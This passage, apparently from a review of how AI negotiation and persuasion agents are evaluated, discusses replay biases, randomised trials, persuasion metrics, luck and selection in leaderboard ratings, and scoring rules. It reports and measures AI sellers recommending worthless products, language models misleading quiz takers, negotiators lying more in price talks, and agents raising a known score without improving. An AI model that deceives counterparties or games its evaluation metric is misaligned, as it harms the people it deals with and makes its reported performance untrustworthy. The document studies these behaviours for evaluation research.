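The smooth threshold curve probably explains some of the gap. In one group of live games, opponents accepted 61% of the time when offered 48%, and 83% of the time when offered exactly half. A curve with roughly the fitted spread that matches the 61% figure would predict only about 68% acceptance at half, so a replay based on it underestimates how often an even split closes a deal.

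Opponents that repeat their logged offers cause a different error. They tend to make stubborn policies look better than they are. Suppose an opponent lowered its demand from 60% to 55% and then 52% because the agent was also making concessions. If a tougher policy never concedes, the replayed opponent still drops to 52%, although the real one might have stayed at 60%.

Tests of self-driving cars have measured this kind of error. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, ran four driving systems through scenes reconstructed from real driving logs. When the other cars repeated their recorded movements, 195 of 656 runs ended in a collision that was not the tested car's fault, usually because a car behind drove into it. When the other cars could brake, the number fell to 9. Collisions that were the tested car's fault rose from 113 to 139, a change that could be due to chance, and the four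 systems ranked in the same order. A replay can therefore rank systems correctly while giving the wrong reason for their failures.

The best evidence from a replay comes from decisions that the log determines, because they don't depend on the fitted curve. They still depend on the assumption that the opponent would have behaved the same way after a different history. Games that the log determines completely are also an unusual sample, because the new policy tends to stay close to the old one in them.

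*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) describes how information from a completed log can bias a simulator's predictions. Suppose customers buy one product 80% of the time when an agent recommends it and another product 20% of the time. If the old agent recommended each product equally often, half of the logged conversations ended in a sale. A simulator that uses this logged rate to fix in advance which customers will buy predicts a 50% sales rate for a new agent that always recommends the first product, when the true rate is 80%.

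Srivastava and Aqlan's thresholds can have a milder version of the same problem. If an opponent refused 45% because the old agent's low opening offer had annoyed it, the replay treats that refusal as a fixed trait and applies it when testing a politer policy too. Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend describing a simulated user only by traits fixed beforehand or by what has happened so far in the conversation.

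This problem is worse in persuasion, where a buyer's trust builds over twenty rounds. Arnold used replays to test sellers that never lied and found no improvement. If the replayed buyers repeated their logged decisions, they could not have rewarded the sellers for being more honest.

Developers can also tune an agent too closely to a snapshot. *IB-RL* (2026) reports that agents trained against one frozen opponent learn to exploit its habits and do much worse against varied opponents. When Srivastava and Aqlan varied their agent's settings one at a time, lowering its maximum early-round offer from 55% to 49% seemed to gain 74 points. The gain was zero in replays fully determined by the log, so they did not count the change as a missed improvement.

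### Interference and repeated opponents

Randomised trials avoid these invented reactions, but the policies in a trial can affect each other. In online marketplaces, for example, a feature that makes some listings more attractive can take bookings from listings without it. A trial then counts those bookings twice, as a gain for one group and a loss for the other. *The Double Diagonal Estimator* (Chawla and Syrgkanis, 2026) notes that such interference can distort estimates by a factor of two or more.

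In GLEE, the interference could also hide an effect. Fu and colleagues' agent remembered its negotiation opponents from one game to the next. If a harsh policy made an opponent with this kind of memory tougher, the gentler policy would do worse in its next game against that opponent, and the trial would understate the difference between the two policies.

A score based on rank is also limited because it only measures performance relative to other players. Learned pricing gained 0.071 against players who mostly set prices in other ways. If every entrant adopted it, the average percentile would still be about 0.5.

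When a trial's games repeat the same opponents, its results are less certain than the number of games would imply, and Galat and Rizoiu acknowledge that their intervals don't allow for this. Hashing splits the games against each opponent between the two policies, so an opponent that is generous to both adds little uncertainty. More uncertainty arises when opponents differ in how they respond to the change in policy.

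Suppose there were 100 opponents, each met equally often, and the gain from learned pricing varied between them with a standard deviation of 0.1. The interval for the average gain against new opponents of the same kind would widen from 0.064–0.077 to about 0.05–0.09. It would still exclude zero, but many smaller effects would be hard to distinguish from zero.

### Checking the delivered policy

A trial can also fail because the agent doesn't play the policy that the developer assigned. If a share f of the games meant for the new policy actually use the old one, then

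measured gain = (1 − f) × true gain

With f at 20%, a true gain of 0.071 would appear as 0.057.

Galat and Rizoiu found three such faults by comparing their agents' actual behaviour with the design. For 54 minutes, games that should have used persuasive wording used the standard template. For about 32 hours, Milton's negotiation setting did not take effect, so the protected agent played some hidden-value games with the random settings meant for the experimental agents. For 94 minutes, a new persuasion rule failed to start. All three faults occurred because the program passed the name of the experimental group instead of the chosen variant.

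They corrected each fault and recorded when the correction took effect. They also wrote a test that sends recorded game states through the live program and checks the resulting messages and moves. Testing the policy code alone could have missed all three faults, because the policies were sound but the program was calling the wrong ones.

Even a rule that is running may affect fewer of an agent's decisions than its author expects. In a sample of Fu and colleagues' bargaining games, a rule for refusing low offers applied in 451 situations, but earlier rules took precedence in 69 of them, and in 12 of those 69 the agent accepted the offer.

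Srivastava and Aqlan ran their logged decisions back through the final code, leaving out the persuasion seller's moves, which involve chance. The code reproduced 139,071 of 139,072 moves exactly. They had earlier found a more serious fault in their data, where the logging system had left out the agent's wins and so distorted every estimate of typical payoffs that the agent took from its own games.

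## Measuring persuasion and the effect of wording

A randomised trial can show that one seller makes more sales than another. In the persuasion game, sales leave out much of what matters, because the seller earns the same from a worthless product as from a good one.

### What a sale leaves out

Suppose a game has ten good products and ten bad ones. Each costs 1, and a good one is worth 3 to the buyer. The table shows four ways the game could go.

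| Seller | Buyer | Sales | Buyer's gain | Good products bought | Bad products refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Follows every recommendation | 10 | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| Honest | Follows half of them | 5 | 10 | 50% | 100% |
| Recommends everything | Follows every recommendation | 20 | 10 | 100% | 0% |
| Recommends everything | Follows half of them | 10 | 5 | 50% | 50% |

With a trusting buyer, lying doubles the seller's sales and halves the buyer's gain. An honest seller with a trusting buyer and a lying seller whose buyer follows half the advice each make ten sales, but the honest seller's buyer earns four times as much. The competition rates the seller only on sales. Shapira and colleagues also report the last two columns for their benchmark, calling them efficiency and fairness. Neither measures honesty, since a buyer can refuse bad products out of distrust. To measure honesty,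 an evaluator has to count how many of the bad products the seller recommended.

Sales don't measure belief change either. The average product in this example is worth 1.5, so a buyer who ignored the seller would buy all twenty. To credit the seller with persuasion, an evaluator needs to know what the buyer would have done without the message.

Studies of political persuasion use a control group to estimate how much a conversation changes people's opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The control group chatted about something unrelated. AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. This design measures belief change well, but the questions have no agreed right answer, so the shift can't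 show whether people ended up better informed.

In the GLEE Competition, an agent could lie often and still rate well. Srivastava and Aqlan's main agent had its best rating in persuasion, at 2,199. They attribute this to honesty being scarce in a pool where sellers lie and buyers trust too little. But after the last change to its rules, the agent recommended the product in 74.6% of its rounds as a seller. If all configurations were equally common and it recommended every good product, it must also have recommended about 44% of the bad ones. The rating is clearly not evidence of honesty, but lying may not explain it either, since it also covers the agent's games as a buyer.

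### How much lying buyers tolerate

Galat and Rizoiu tested this directly in a preregistered experiment, fixing the design and analysis before seeing the results. Their four experimental agents recommended every good product. For bad products, the program assigned each game a recommendation rate of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The team assigned 7,391 games of 20 rounds and did not look at the outcomes until a preset stopping time. The agents' actual rates were all within 0.3 percentage points of the assigned ones.

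The main tests cover the 6,425 games in which the agent sent a bare signal or its standard text. Galat and Rizoiu used the obedience formula described earlier to separate games in which buying everything at least breaks even from games in which it loses money. They separately analysed games in which the seller didn't know the buyer's value.

Where buying everything at least breaks even, recommending everything raised the sales rate from 0.613 to 0.807, or from about 12 to 16 sales per game. The 95% interval for the increase in the rate is 0.147 to 0.241.

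Theory predicts a larger increase. An obedient buyer, who follows every recommendation, buys only the good products from an honest seller but every product from a seller who recommends them all, so the predicted gain equals the share of bad products. The actual gain was 52% of the predicted gain, which implies that about 37% of the products were bad. An obedient buyer would then have bought about 63% of an honest seller's products, close to the actual 61%. Most of the shortfall therefore came from buyers who refused products when the seller recommended everything.

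Those buyers had good reason to be wary. A recommendation given for every product carries no information, so about six of the 16 products they bought per game were worthless.

Recommending everything lowered the sales rate by 0.067, or about 1.3 sales per game, in games where buying everything loses money. The theory predicts a decrease, but a buyer who knew the seller's policy would have stopped buying altogether. Buyers in the games had to learn the policy from bad purchases, and they lost money on average each time they bought from such a seller.

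Buyers learned within games to buy less from sellers who recommended everything. Across all configurations, they bought 78% of these sellers' products in the first round. By the sixth round, they bought 46%, the same share as from honest sellers. Between the early and late rounds, the purchase rate fell 12.3 percentage points more with these sellers than with honest ones.

From the sixth round on, honest and lying sellers sold equally often on average, but the honest ones sold mostly good products if buyers followed their advice. The liars' overall advantage came from the first five rounds. Lying would probably be less attractive in a longer game, so the choice of 20 rounds partly determines which kind of seller looks better.

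The experiment compares full lying with full honesty, but few entrants would start from full honesty. Milton's existing policy, for example, already recommended everything late in the game when buyers could afford it. Galat and Rizoiu used the results to write new rules for when to lie, then tested them against the existing policy for eight hours, with about 250 games per policy. The new rules raised the sales rate by 0.038, with an interval from −0.030 to 0.107, so the gain could be zero.

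They also found that the formula allows a seller to recommend everything in too many configurations. In configurations where it only just allows this, recommending everything did worse in each of three later comparisons. The comparisons were not randomised, but the team went back to the older policy for those configurations.

### Randomised wording and moral appeals

In games with free text, Galat and Rizoiu also randomised the wording. Half of these games used a standard template, a quarter used more persuasive rhetoric, and a quarter used only "Yes." or "No." The one-word messages had about the same sales rate as the template (difference −0.001, 95% interval −0.049 to 0.047). The rhetoric had a slightly lower rate than the template (difference −0.044, 95% interval −0.092 to 0.003). The team treats these comparisons as exploratory, but the second interval suggests that this particular rhetoric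 increased the sales rate by 0.003 at most.

Arnold's messages seem to show the opposite. Arnold's agent used a language model to write messages around one of five moral appeals: care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity. These appeals come from moral foundations theory, which traces people's moral judgements to a few basic concerns. Arnold labelled 9,337 of the agent's persuasion messages by counting words associated with each appeal.

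| Appeal | Messages | Purchase rate, all messages | Share advising against buying | Purchase rate, sales pitches | Purchase rate, pitches for bad products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | 2,667 | 65.8% | 6.3% | 68.4% | 73.5% |
| Purity | 2,119 | 57.3% | 11.4% | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| Fairness | 2,115 | 56.1% | 16.9% | 63.9% | 74.1% |
| Authority | 311 | 49.2% | 7.4% | 52.1% | 70.5% |
| Care | 2,125 | 30.9% | 50.1% | 49.8% | 59.6% |

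Across all messages, loyalty appeals led to a purchase more than twice as often as care appeals. But half of the care messages were honest advice not to buy, and a buyer who followed that advice counted as a failure even though the message had worked as intended.

Buyers bought after 49.8% of the care pitches and, by subtraction, after about 12% of the care warnings. There were about as many warnings as pitches, so the combined rate was 30.9%. When Arnold compared only sales pitches, the gap between loyalty and care fell from 34.8 percentage points to 18.6. Among pitches for bad products, the gap was 13.9 points.

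The labels are also doubtful. The words that most often marked a message as care were "protect", "safe", "secure" and "risk", which a seller naturally uses in a warning. When Arnold removed such words from the list, only 14 of the 2,125 care messages kept their label. The care category therefore mostly identifies talk about safety, and may be of little use for studying compassion as a sales technique.

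#### Who received which message

The remaining 18.6 points could still come from differences between buyers. Such differences probably explain why, for every appeal in the table, pitches for bad products sold better than pitches overall. Buyers couldn't see the quality before buying, but Arnold's agent chose when to lie. It never bluffed in the first three rounds and stopped bluffing after three refusals in a row, so its bluffs went disproportionately to buyers who were already buying.

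The agent chose its appeals in a similar way, favouring those that had worked before. Suppose wording has no effect, and the agent meets one buyer who buys everything and another who buys nothing. It starts with appeals to loyalty for both. The willing buyer keeps buying, so the agent keeps appealing to loyalty and makes 20 sales in 20 rounds. The unwilling buyer refuses four appeals to loyalty, so the agent switches to appeals to care for the other 16 rounds and sells nothing. Appeals to loyalty then have a success rate of 83%, and appeals to care have a success rate of 0%.

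Arnold acknowledges this problem and describes the results as correlational. After controlling for product quality and the round, the odds of a purchase are still about twice as high after a loyalty pitch as after a care pitch. But those controls can't account for how much the buyer already trusted the agent. The same caution applies to the results for warmth in the MIT competition.

Arnold found much smaller differences in the other two game families. Acceptance rates across the appeals ranged from 12.4% to 18.1% in bargaining and from 2.8% to 5.1% in negotiation. Arnold suggests that wording matters most in persuasion because the buyer has to rely on the seller's words. Another possible reason is that only persuasion has messages that advise against a deal, and these account for much of the raw gap.

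#### What the p-value leaves open

The association between appeal and purchase has a p-value of 3.7 × 10^−132. This is the probability of differences at least this large if appeals and purchases were unrelated and every message were an independent trial. Chance is therefore an implausible explanation if the messages are independent, but the association could arise either because the appeal causes purchases or because the agent sends it to willing buyers.

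The messages are not independent either, because they came from 725 games, about 13 per game, and one trusting buyer can account for many sales in a row. Arnold allowed for this by clustering the messages by game, which treats each game as the independent unit. The test statistic fell from 616.7 to 263.5, roughly as if there had been 4,000 independent messages instead of 9,337. The association was still far too strong to be chance, even among sales pitches alone, where the statistic was 65.1 and the p-value about 2 × 10^−13.

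Clustering by opponent would be stricter, since the same buyer may appear in several games, but Arnold's records did not include the opponent's identity. If the 725 games involved only 100 opponents, and messages to one opponent were as alike across games as within a game, the statistic for sales pitches would fall to about 14, with a p-value of about 0.006. The change would be much smaller if the agent met most opponents only once or twice, as Arnold reports.

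Either kind of clustering changes only the margin of error around the 18.6-point gap, so it can't correct for an agent that matches its appeals to its buyers.

Randomisation would correct for it. The agent would first decide whether to recommend the product, then draw the appeal at random. If Arnold had done this for the 7,484 sales pitches, each appeal would have been used in about 1,500 of them. That is enough for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five percentage points between two appeals.

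A much larger experiment with people shows that the wording of a prompt can have a clear effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three studies with 76,977 participants and randomly gave the language model one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling the model to use facts and evidence shifted political opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction.

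Arnold's messages fit part of this pattern. Messages that relied on evidence led to a purchase 62.4% of the time, compared with 44.1% for those that relied on intuition. But Arnold also chose this style adaptively, and most of its buyers were probably programs.

Factual claims in the political conversations were often wrong. When the researchers prompted one version of GPT-4o to use information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. An evaluation based only on opinion change would have given a higher score to the prompt that produced less accurate claims.

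### Free text and the yes/no signal

Shapira and colleagues used their regression to compare GLEE's two message formats, free text and a bare yes/no recommendation, in games between language models. The table shows how the results changed, in percentage points, when the seller could write freely.

| Buyer | Does the seller know the buyer's value? | Good products bought | Bad products refused |
|---|---|---|---|
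| One lasting buyer | Yes | −13.6 | −12.7 |
| One lasting buyer | No | −9.0 | −2.2 |
| New buyer each round | Yes | −19.0 | −22.0 |
| New buyer each round | No | −11.5 | −15.6 |

With free text, buyers bought fewer of the good products and generally more of the bad ones, which made the market less efficient. But in bargaining, free text slightly improved efficiency.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because buyers can check product quality after each round. A seller can build trust by being right, and free text may only add noise. The comparison doesn't show whether sellers became less honest when they could write or buyers became worse at interpreting honest advice.

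Galat and Rizoiu's experiment fixed how often the seller lied. In settings where a buyer who bought everything would at least break even, sellers who recommended everything sold 84.1% of products with a bare signal and 75.5% with text. The 95% intervals overlap slightly, so this is only moderate evidence that buyers respond differently to text even when the seller's honesty stays the same. Newer models than the thirteen in Shapira and colleagues' data may also handle free text better.

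### Scoring truthful and misleading persuasion separately

An evaluator can avoid much of this ambiguity by using questions with known answers and telling the persuader which answer to defend. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruiting 1,242 people. Some took a ten-question quiz alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers randomly assigned the persuader the right or the wrong one.

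Quiz takers earned more money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned more when the quiz taker chose the answer they were defending.

| Quiz taker's situation | Correct answers | Difference from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% | – |
| Claude defends the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 |
| A person defends the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 |
| Claude defends the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 |
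| A person defends the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 |

Claude was better than the paid human persuaders at both helping and misleading quiz takers. Overall, quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with a person. These figures combine the questions where persuasion helped quiz takers with those where it harmed them.

A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, gives an even stronger reason to report separate scores, because the combined score alone would have hidden the model's one clear advantage. Neither its combined score nor its score when defending right answers differed reliably from those of the human persuaders in the first study. But when it defended wrong answers, quiz takers chose them 34.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for human persuaders on the same types of question.

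Claude's influence declined during the quiz, much as purchases did in GLEE. It began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point per question. The decline was clear only when Claude defended wrong answers, which suggests that quiz takers were learning to resist misleading arguments in particular.

How quickly people learn this can depend on whether they find out the correct answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a series of reasoning questions with an AI adviser that was always right, always wrong, or right half the time. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the adviser that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded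 them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

GLEE's buyers learn after every round whether the product was good. Customers who buy financial advice or a food supplement may wait years to find out, so a dishonest seller could keep their trust for much longer than the six rounds it lasted in the competition.

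## What a score says about the agent

Fu and colleagues' agent finished first in the GLEE Competition, and Arnold's finished 55th of 198 teams. These results give a firm good reason to choose the first agent to bargain with its suppliers only if the gap is too large to be due to luck and nobody picked the score to report because it was high. The firm must also get whatever produced the score, the scoring rule must have rewarded what the firm wants, and the result must carry over to its suppliers.

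### Luck

If an agent's percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their standard deviation is 1/√12, or about 0.289. The rating formula multiplies percentiles by 8,000, so the rating for a single game has a standard deviation of about 2,300 points. To estimate the agent's mean to within 50 points either way, with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs

n = (1.96 × 2,309 / 50)² ≈ 8,200

independent games. A live experiment fits this calculation well. By the same formula, the difference between two identical agents with 8,000 games each should have a margin of error of about 72 points, and Srivastava and Aqlan report 74.

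A running rating is less precise than the mean of all an agent's games, because old games lose their weight. In a stable pool, with a step of η, its standard deviation is

2,309 × √(η / (2 − η))

which is about 73 points at GLEE's minimum step of 0.2%. An average of 1,000 games would be equally precise, so an agent that has played 100,000 games has no advantage here over one that has played 5,000. Two equally good agents will often end 100 points apart, and about one time in twenty they will end more than 200 apart.

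Three of Srivastava and Aqlan's replicas ended on the same policy but had bargaining ratings of 1,987, 2,168 and 2,231. Luck in independent games would spread three identical agents this widely only about one time in twenty. Repeated games against the same opponents are not independent, and they probably widened the gap. The replicas had also each spent 45 hours testing a different set of modified rules, but these trials are a poor explanation for the spread. The replica that tested modified bargaining rules finished in the middle, and each replica played roughly 18,000 more bargaining games after its trial, so the trial would have had almost no weight left in a rating with a 0.2% step.

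In negotiation, the same three replicas ended with ratings of 1,970, 1,971 and 1,972, much closer together than the calculation predicts. Many negotiation games have no zone of agreement, so many players tie at zero and the percentiles vary less. A single margin of error for the whole leaderboard would therefore be too narrow for some ratings and too wide for others.

Luck of this kind doesn't explain first place. Fu and colleagues' overall rating of about 2,595 is nearly 600 points above the middle of the scale, while the average of three independent ratings has a standard deviation of about 42.

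Organisers can help readers by printing a margin of error beside each rating. Zhu and colleagues do this in PieArena with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that uses shares of the gain instead of wins and losses. The expected share of model i against model j is

1 / (1 + exp(−(skill_i − skill_j + first-speaker effect + role effect)))

so with the last two effects at zero, a lead of 0.4 in skill corresponds to 60% of the gain. When the models negotiated several issues without extra tools, the intervals of several leading models overlapped substantially, so their exact order meant little.

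### Selection

The GLEE Competition (2026) leaderboard ranks each account once, by its highest-rated agent. If an account has four identical agents and each rating has a standard error of 100, the highest rating will be on average 103 points above the agents' true level. The excess is 56 points with two agents and 154 with ten.

Selection can also inflate the top score across the whole field. If all 488 agents in the bargaining game had been equally good and their ratings had varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of 73, the leader would still have been about 220 points above the average. Fu and colleagues' bargaining rating of 2,760 is much further above the average than that, but on a leaderboard this size, a top score 200 points above the average could be due entirely to selection.

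A peak rating is also a selected figure, because it is the highest of many readings. An agent of constant strength that plays 5,000 games in a stable pool should peak roughly 150 points above its average. Arnold's negotiation rating peaked at 2,131 after 5,418 games, so an agent of about median strength could have reached that peak. Arnold also reports the final place, which isn't selected in this way.

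Developers also select when they decide which changes to keep. If a team tests forty changes that do nothing, on average one will show a gain with a 95% interval entirely above zero. Such decisions can be reversed repeatedly. In Fu and colleagues' records, a bargaining rule based on Rubinstein's theory went live twice and lost its control over moves twice within eight revisions. A team can correct for this selection by choosing a version on one set of games and reporting its results on later games.

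### Who or what earned the score

Fu and colleagues' agent won, but crediting a language model with the win is particularly awkward. A coding model, GPT-5.5, wrote and revised the agent. GPT-5.5 read the records of finished games, reconstructed what information the agent had before a poor decision, changed the part of the program responsible, and usually added a test to stop the mistake from returning. Of the project's 725 revisions, 530 changed the strategy code, and the number of tests on the main version grew from 165 to 595.

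The agent hardly used a language model during play. In a sample of games with the final programs, ordinary code chose 10,244 of 10,292 moves, not counting messages. A small statistical model chose eight, and the logs don't show what chose the other 40. Decisions took at most 0.2 milliseconds on average. Earlier versions could use a language model to pick a move, but the model changed the program's choice only ten times in 57,179 recorded moves.

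The rating therefore measures the final program most directly. It is much weaker evidence about the things that produced the program.

| Possible source of the win | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| The final program | Freeze it and play it against other programs in the same pool |
| The coding model | Give a different model the same instructions and the same number of games |
| The developers | Give a different team the same coding model and number of games |
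| Access to feedback | Let the same team and model learn from fewer games, or from none |

The competition included only something like the first comparison. Fu and colleagues call for controlled comparisons, and their repository doesn't show that a single fixed model produced all the revisions. Each of the other comparisons would also need several development runs, because the same model with the same instructions could write a better or worse program each time.

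Some evidence suggests that the amount of feedback was not decisive. The winning agent had played 42,917 games, while Srivastava and Aqlan's main agent had played 117,280 and their account finished 26th. But the two teams differed in almost everything else, including how they used their records.

Other evaluations make it easier to tell what produced a score by holding part of the agent fixed. Vaccaro and colleagues used the same language model throughout the MIT competition, while Zhu and colleagues ran thirteen language models both with and without private notes and a plan for each round. In a job negotiation that pairs of students also played, these aids raised the joint value reached by two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 from 80.0% to 90.3% of the maximum, and by two copies of GPT-5 from 96.0% to 97.0%. The aids closed more than half of the gap between the two models, so a ranking of models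 without them would have been a poor guide for a firm that planned to add the aids.

The language model can also matter a great deal when the program sets the prices. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) tested a buyer whose offers rose steadily from 50% to 100% of its budget. This buyer closed 76.7% of its single-product negotiations with Gemini 3 Flash, but only 4.9% with the open model gpt-oss-120b. The price schedule and the seller were the same, so a score for the schedule would have depended almost entirely on the language model used with it.

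Some agents switch between a model and a program during a game. Zhang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 for some decisions, and ordinary code took over whenever the model was unavailable, gave an invalid move or went over its budget. Readers need to know how often the code moved instead before they can credit such an agent's score to Claude.

### Own payoff and joint gain

A score may reward the wrong behavior even when its source is clear. GLEE's rating counts only the player's own payoff, so an agent can raise it by destroying value. Suppose two players divide $100, and each round of delay cuts the money's value by 10% for both. An even split in the first round gives them $50 each. If one player holds out until the third round and gets 65%, the shares are worth $52.65 and $28.35. Holding out improves that player's rating because it gains $2.65, even though the other player loses $21.65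 and the total value falls by $19.

An evaluator who wants to reward joint gain still has to choose a measure. Cosentino and colleagues report several for their car sales, including the total gain, the distance from a Pareto-efficient contract and the distance from the Nash bargaining solution. A contract is Pareto-efficient if no other contract would help one side without hurting the other. The Nash bargaining solution is the contract with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The table shows how these measures can rank five invented contracts differently.

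| Contract | A's gain | B's gain | Total | Product | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | **70** | 15 | 85 | 1,050 | 15 |
| Q | 60 | 35 | **95** | 2,100 | 35 |
| R | 52 | 42 | 94 | **2,184** | 42 |
| S | 45 | **45** | 90 | 2,025 | **45** |
| T | 40 | 30 | 70 | 1,200 | 30 |

Contract T is bad because Q, R and S are all better for both sides. The other four contracts are efficient, and each comes first on at least one measure. P is best for A, Q has the largest total gain, R has the largest product of gains (the Nash solution), and S is the most equal. The total depends on how the evaluator scales each side's gains. If B's gains counted double, R would have a larger total than Q, and R would still have the largest product.

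#### Lying and reputation

A scoring rule that rewards only the agent's own share can reward lying. Zhu and colleagues had language models judge how often each negotiator lied and what reputation it would earn, and checked these judgments against human annotations. An agent that lied more than its opponent took about 1.9 percentage points more of the gain for each standard deviation of difference in lying. An agent with a better reputation than its opponent took about 1.8 points less. These are correlations, and the second could arise partly because the judges think less of a negotiator that takes a large share.

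The incentive to lie probably varies with the type of game. OpenAI's o4-mini, since superseded, lied in 6.4% of cases when it negotiated several issues and in 46.8% when it negotiated only the price. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a price negotiation allows more claims that nobody can check, such as a rival quote.

#### Gains that the price does not show

People can value improvements that a payoff formula leaves out. In the experiment reported in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), pairs of people reached a deal on their own. A language model that kept each side's information confidential then proposed a revised deal, and both people accepted it in 86.7% of pairs. In 73 of 75 pairs, the proposal left the price unchanged. It added terms such as when and how to pay, who would handle the transfer, and what assurances the seller would give.

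Satisfaction with the final agreement was 0.44 standard deviations higher than in a control group, and perceived fairness was 0.40 higher. A formula based only on price would have given the old and new deals the same score in nearly every case. The high acceptance rate is also useful evidence because either person could have kept the original deal.

#### AgoraBench

Oh and colleagues tried to build human preferences into the score itself. Their benchmark, AgoraBench, has nine market settings, including a monopoly, payment by instalments and a seller with a bad reputation. It scores a buyer by

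1.01 × surplus + 0.88 × bargaining power + 1.10 × match

Surplus is the part of the possible gain that the buyer keeps. Bargaining power is how far the buyer moves the price from the seller's opening figure towards the seller's cost. Match is how similar the description of the product the buyer gets is to the description of the one it wanted.

For example, suppose a buyer would pay up to $500 for a camera that cost the seller $400, and the seller opens at $550. If they settle on $450, the surplus is 50/100, or 0.5, and the bargaining power is 100/150, or 0.67. With a match of 1, the score is about 2.2.

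The researchers chose the weights by asking 180 crowd workers which of two negotiations was better. The combined score predicted the workers' choices better than profit did, with an AUC of 0.80 against 0.68. The AUC is the chance that a measure ranks a preferred negotiation above a rejected one, so random guessing would get 0.5.

Judging by the formula, the improvement probably came from including the match between the product and what the buyer wants. For one product in one setting, surplus and bargaining power both fall in a straight line as the price rises, so the combined score ranks any two prices exactly as profit would. The two rankings can differ only when buyers get different products or the settings differ. Similar descriptions are an imperfect measure of the match, because a camera that doesn't fit the buyer's lenses may have almost the same description as one that does.

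The score also covers only the buyer. When Oh and colleagues allowed deception in the market, buyers' scores rose by about 0.10 on average. Crowd workers who judge a buyer's performance are not asked whether the seller got a fair deal, so a score can match human preferences and still reward the same behaviour as a score based on profit.

Oh and colleagues also gave the buyers the scoring formula as guidance. Against a DeepSeek seller, the average score for single products rose from 1.58 to 1.75, and buyers began to estimate the seller's cost explicitly. An agent that knows the formula can improve its score without becoming a better buyer, so the researchers were right to check the result in other ways. A separate language model also preferred the guided buyers' negotiations in most comparisons, though it too judged success from the buyer's side.

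### Transfer to other settings

The same older models show that a score in one market can be a poor guide to the score in another. Among five GPT and Gemini models, GPT-4o scored highest in AgoraBench's ordinary market but lowest in the market with several products and payment by instalments. It was only slightly behind the next-lowest model there, but it had clearly lost its lead.

Scores also differ between game families within GLEE. Fu and colleagues' agent was rated about 500 points lower in persuasion than in the other two, although the same team built all three parts with the same method. A firm that needed a sales agent would learn little from the agent's bargaining rating.

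Opponents can change the result as much as the task does, as the demand game with Firm, Fair and Soft showed. A company can run a small version of Smith and colleagues' test with unfamiliar partners by having a few candidate agents negotiate past deals against staff who play the suppliers. The company would learn more about its own market from this than from a 100-point difference on a public leaderboard.

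### For and against judging by outcomes

Despite these problems, there is a strong case for scoring agents by outcomes. Earning money from an unwilling opponent is difficult, and an agent that can describe a good strategy may be unable to carry it out. Cosentino and colleagues' informed sellers would have done well on a written test of what the buyer wanted, but they gained nothing from knowing it.

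An agent's outcomes also depend on skills that are hard to test separately. The GLEE Competition's call for participation lists generating language, reasoning strategically, adapting to other players and making decisions with economic consequences. An agent that is weak at any of these can lose money, and the evaluator doesn't have to decide in advance how much each matters. Zhu and colleagues add that negotiations are harder to game than ordinary tests because they have no fixed answer key.

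A total score that combines several skills can hide a serious weakness. In PieArena, Grok 3 calculated correctly in only 15.3% of cases but still had middling results. A firm with a complicated contract would want to know about this problem before letting the agent sign it, even if arithmetic arguably matters little in PieArena's negotiations. Equal totals can also come from very different behaviour, as the chip-trading experiment showed with people and GPT-4o.

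Outcomes are hard to fake, but an agent can achieve good ones in ways its users would reject. In the MIT competition, Inject+Voss used a trick to get its good prices. Under GLEE's rating, an agent would also have received full credit for selling worthless products.

It therefore makes sense to report other measures alongside the outcome. TERMS-Bench, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, separately measures the value an agent earns, whether it makes deals only when it should, how well it understands its opponent, and whether it follows the rules. For tests of a single component, Zhang and colleagues recommend recording the payoff and what the agent knew before each move, and checking that the component changed the move. An evaluator can use these records to distinguish a useless component from a useful one that never took effect.

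The table applies these points to claims that a developer or buyer might want to make from a leaderboard like GLEE's.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Does the leaderboard supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent recently earned more than most players in similar games | Its rating, the number of games and a margin of error | Mostly, though readers have to estimate the margin |
| Agent A did better than agent B in this pool | A gap of more than about 200 points in one game family, over the same period | Only when the gap is large |
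| The new version is better than the old one | Randomised games between the two versions' policies and the same pool | No |
| The underlying language model negotiates well | Several models with the same code, prompts and tools | No |
| The development method works | Repeated development runs with and without the method | No |
| The agent creates value for both sides | Both players' payoffs and the best joint result available | No |
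| The agent is honest | A record of what it knew and what it told the other side | No |
| The agent does well against people | Separate results for enough games against people | No |
| The agent will do well in a particular market | Tests with that market's opponents, stakes and rules | No |
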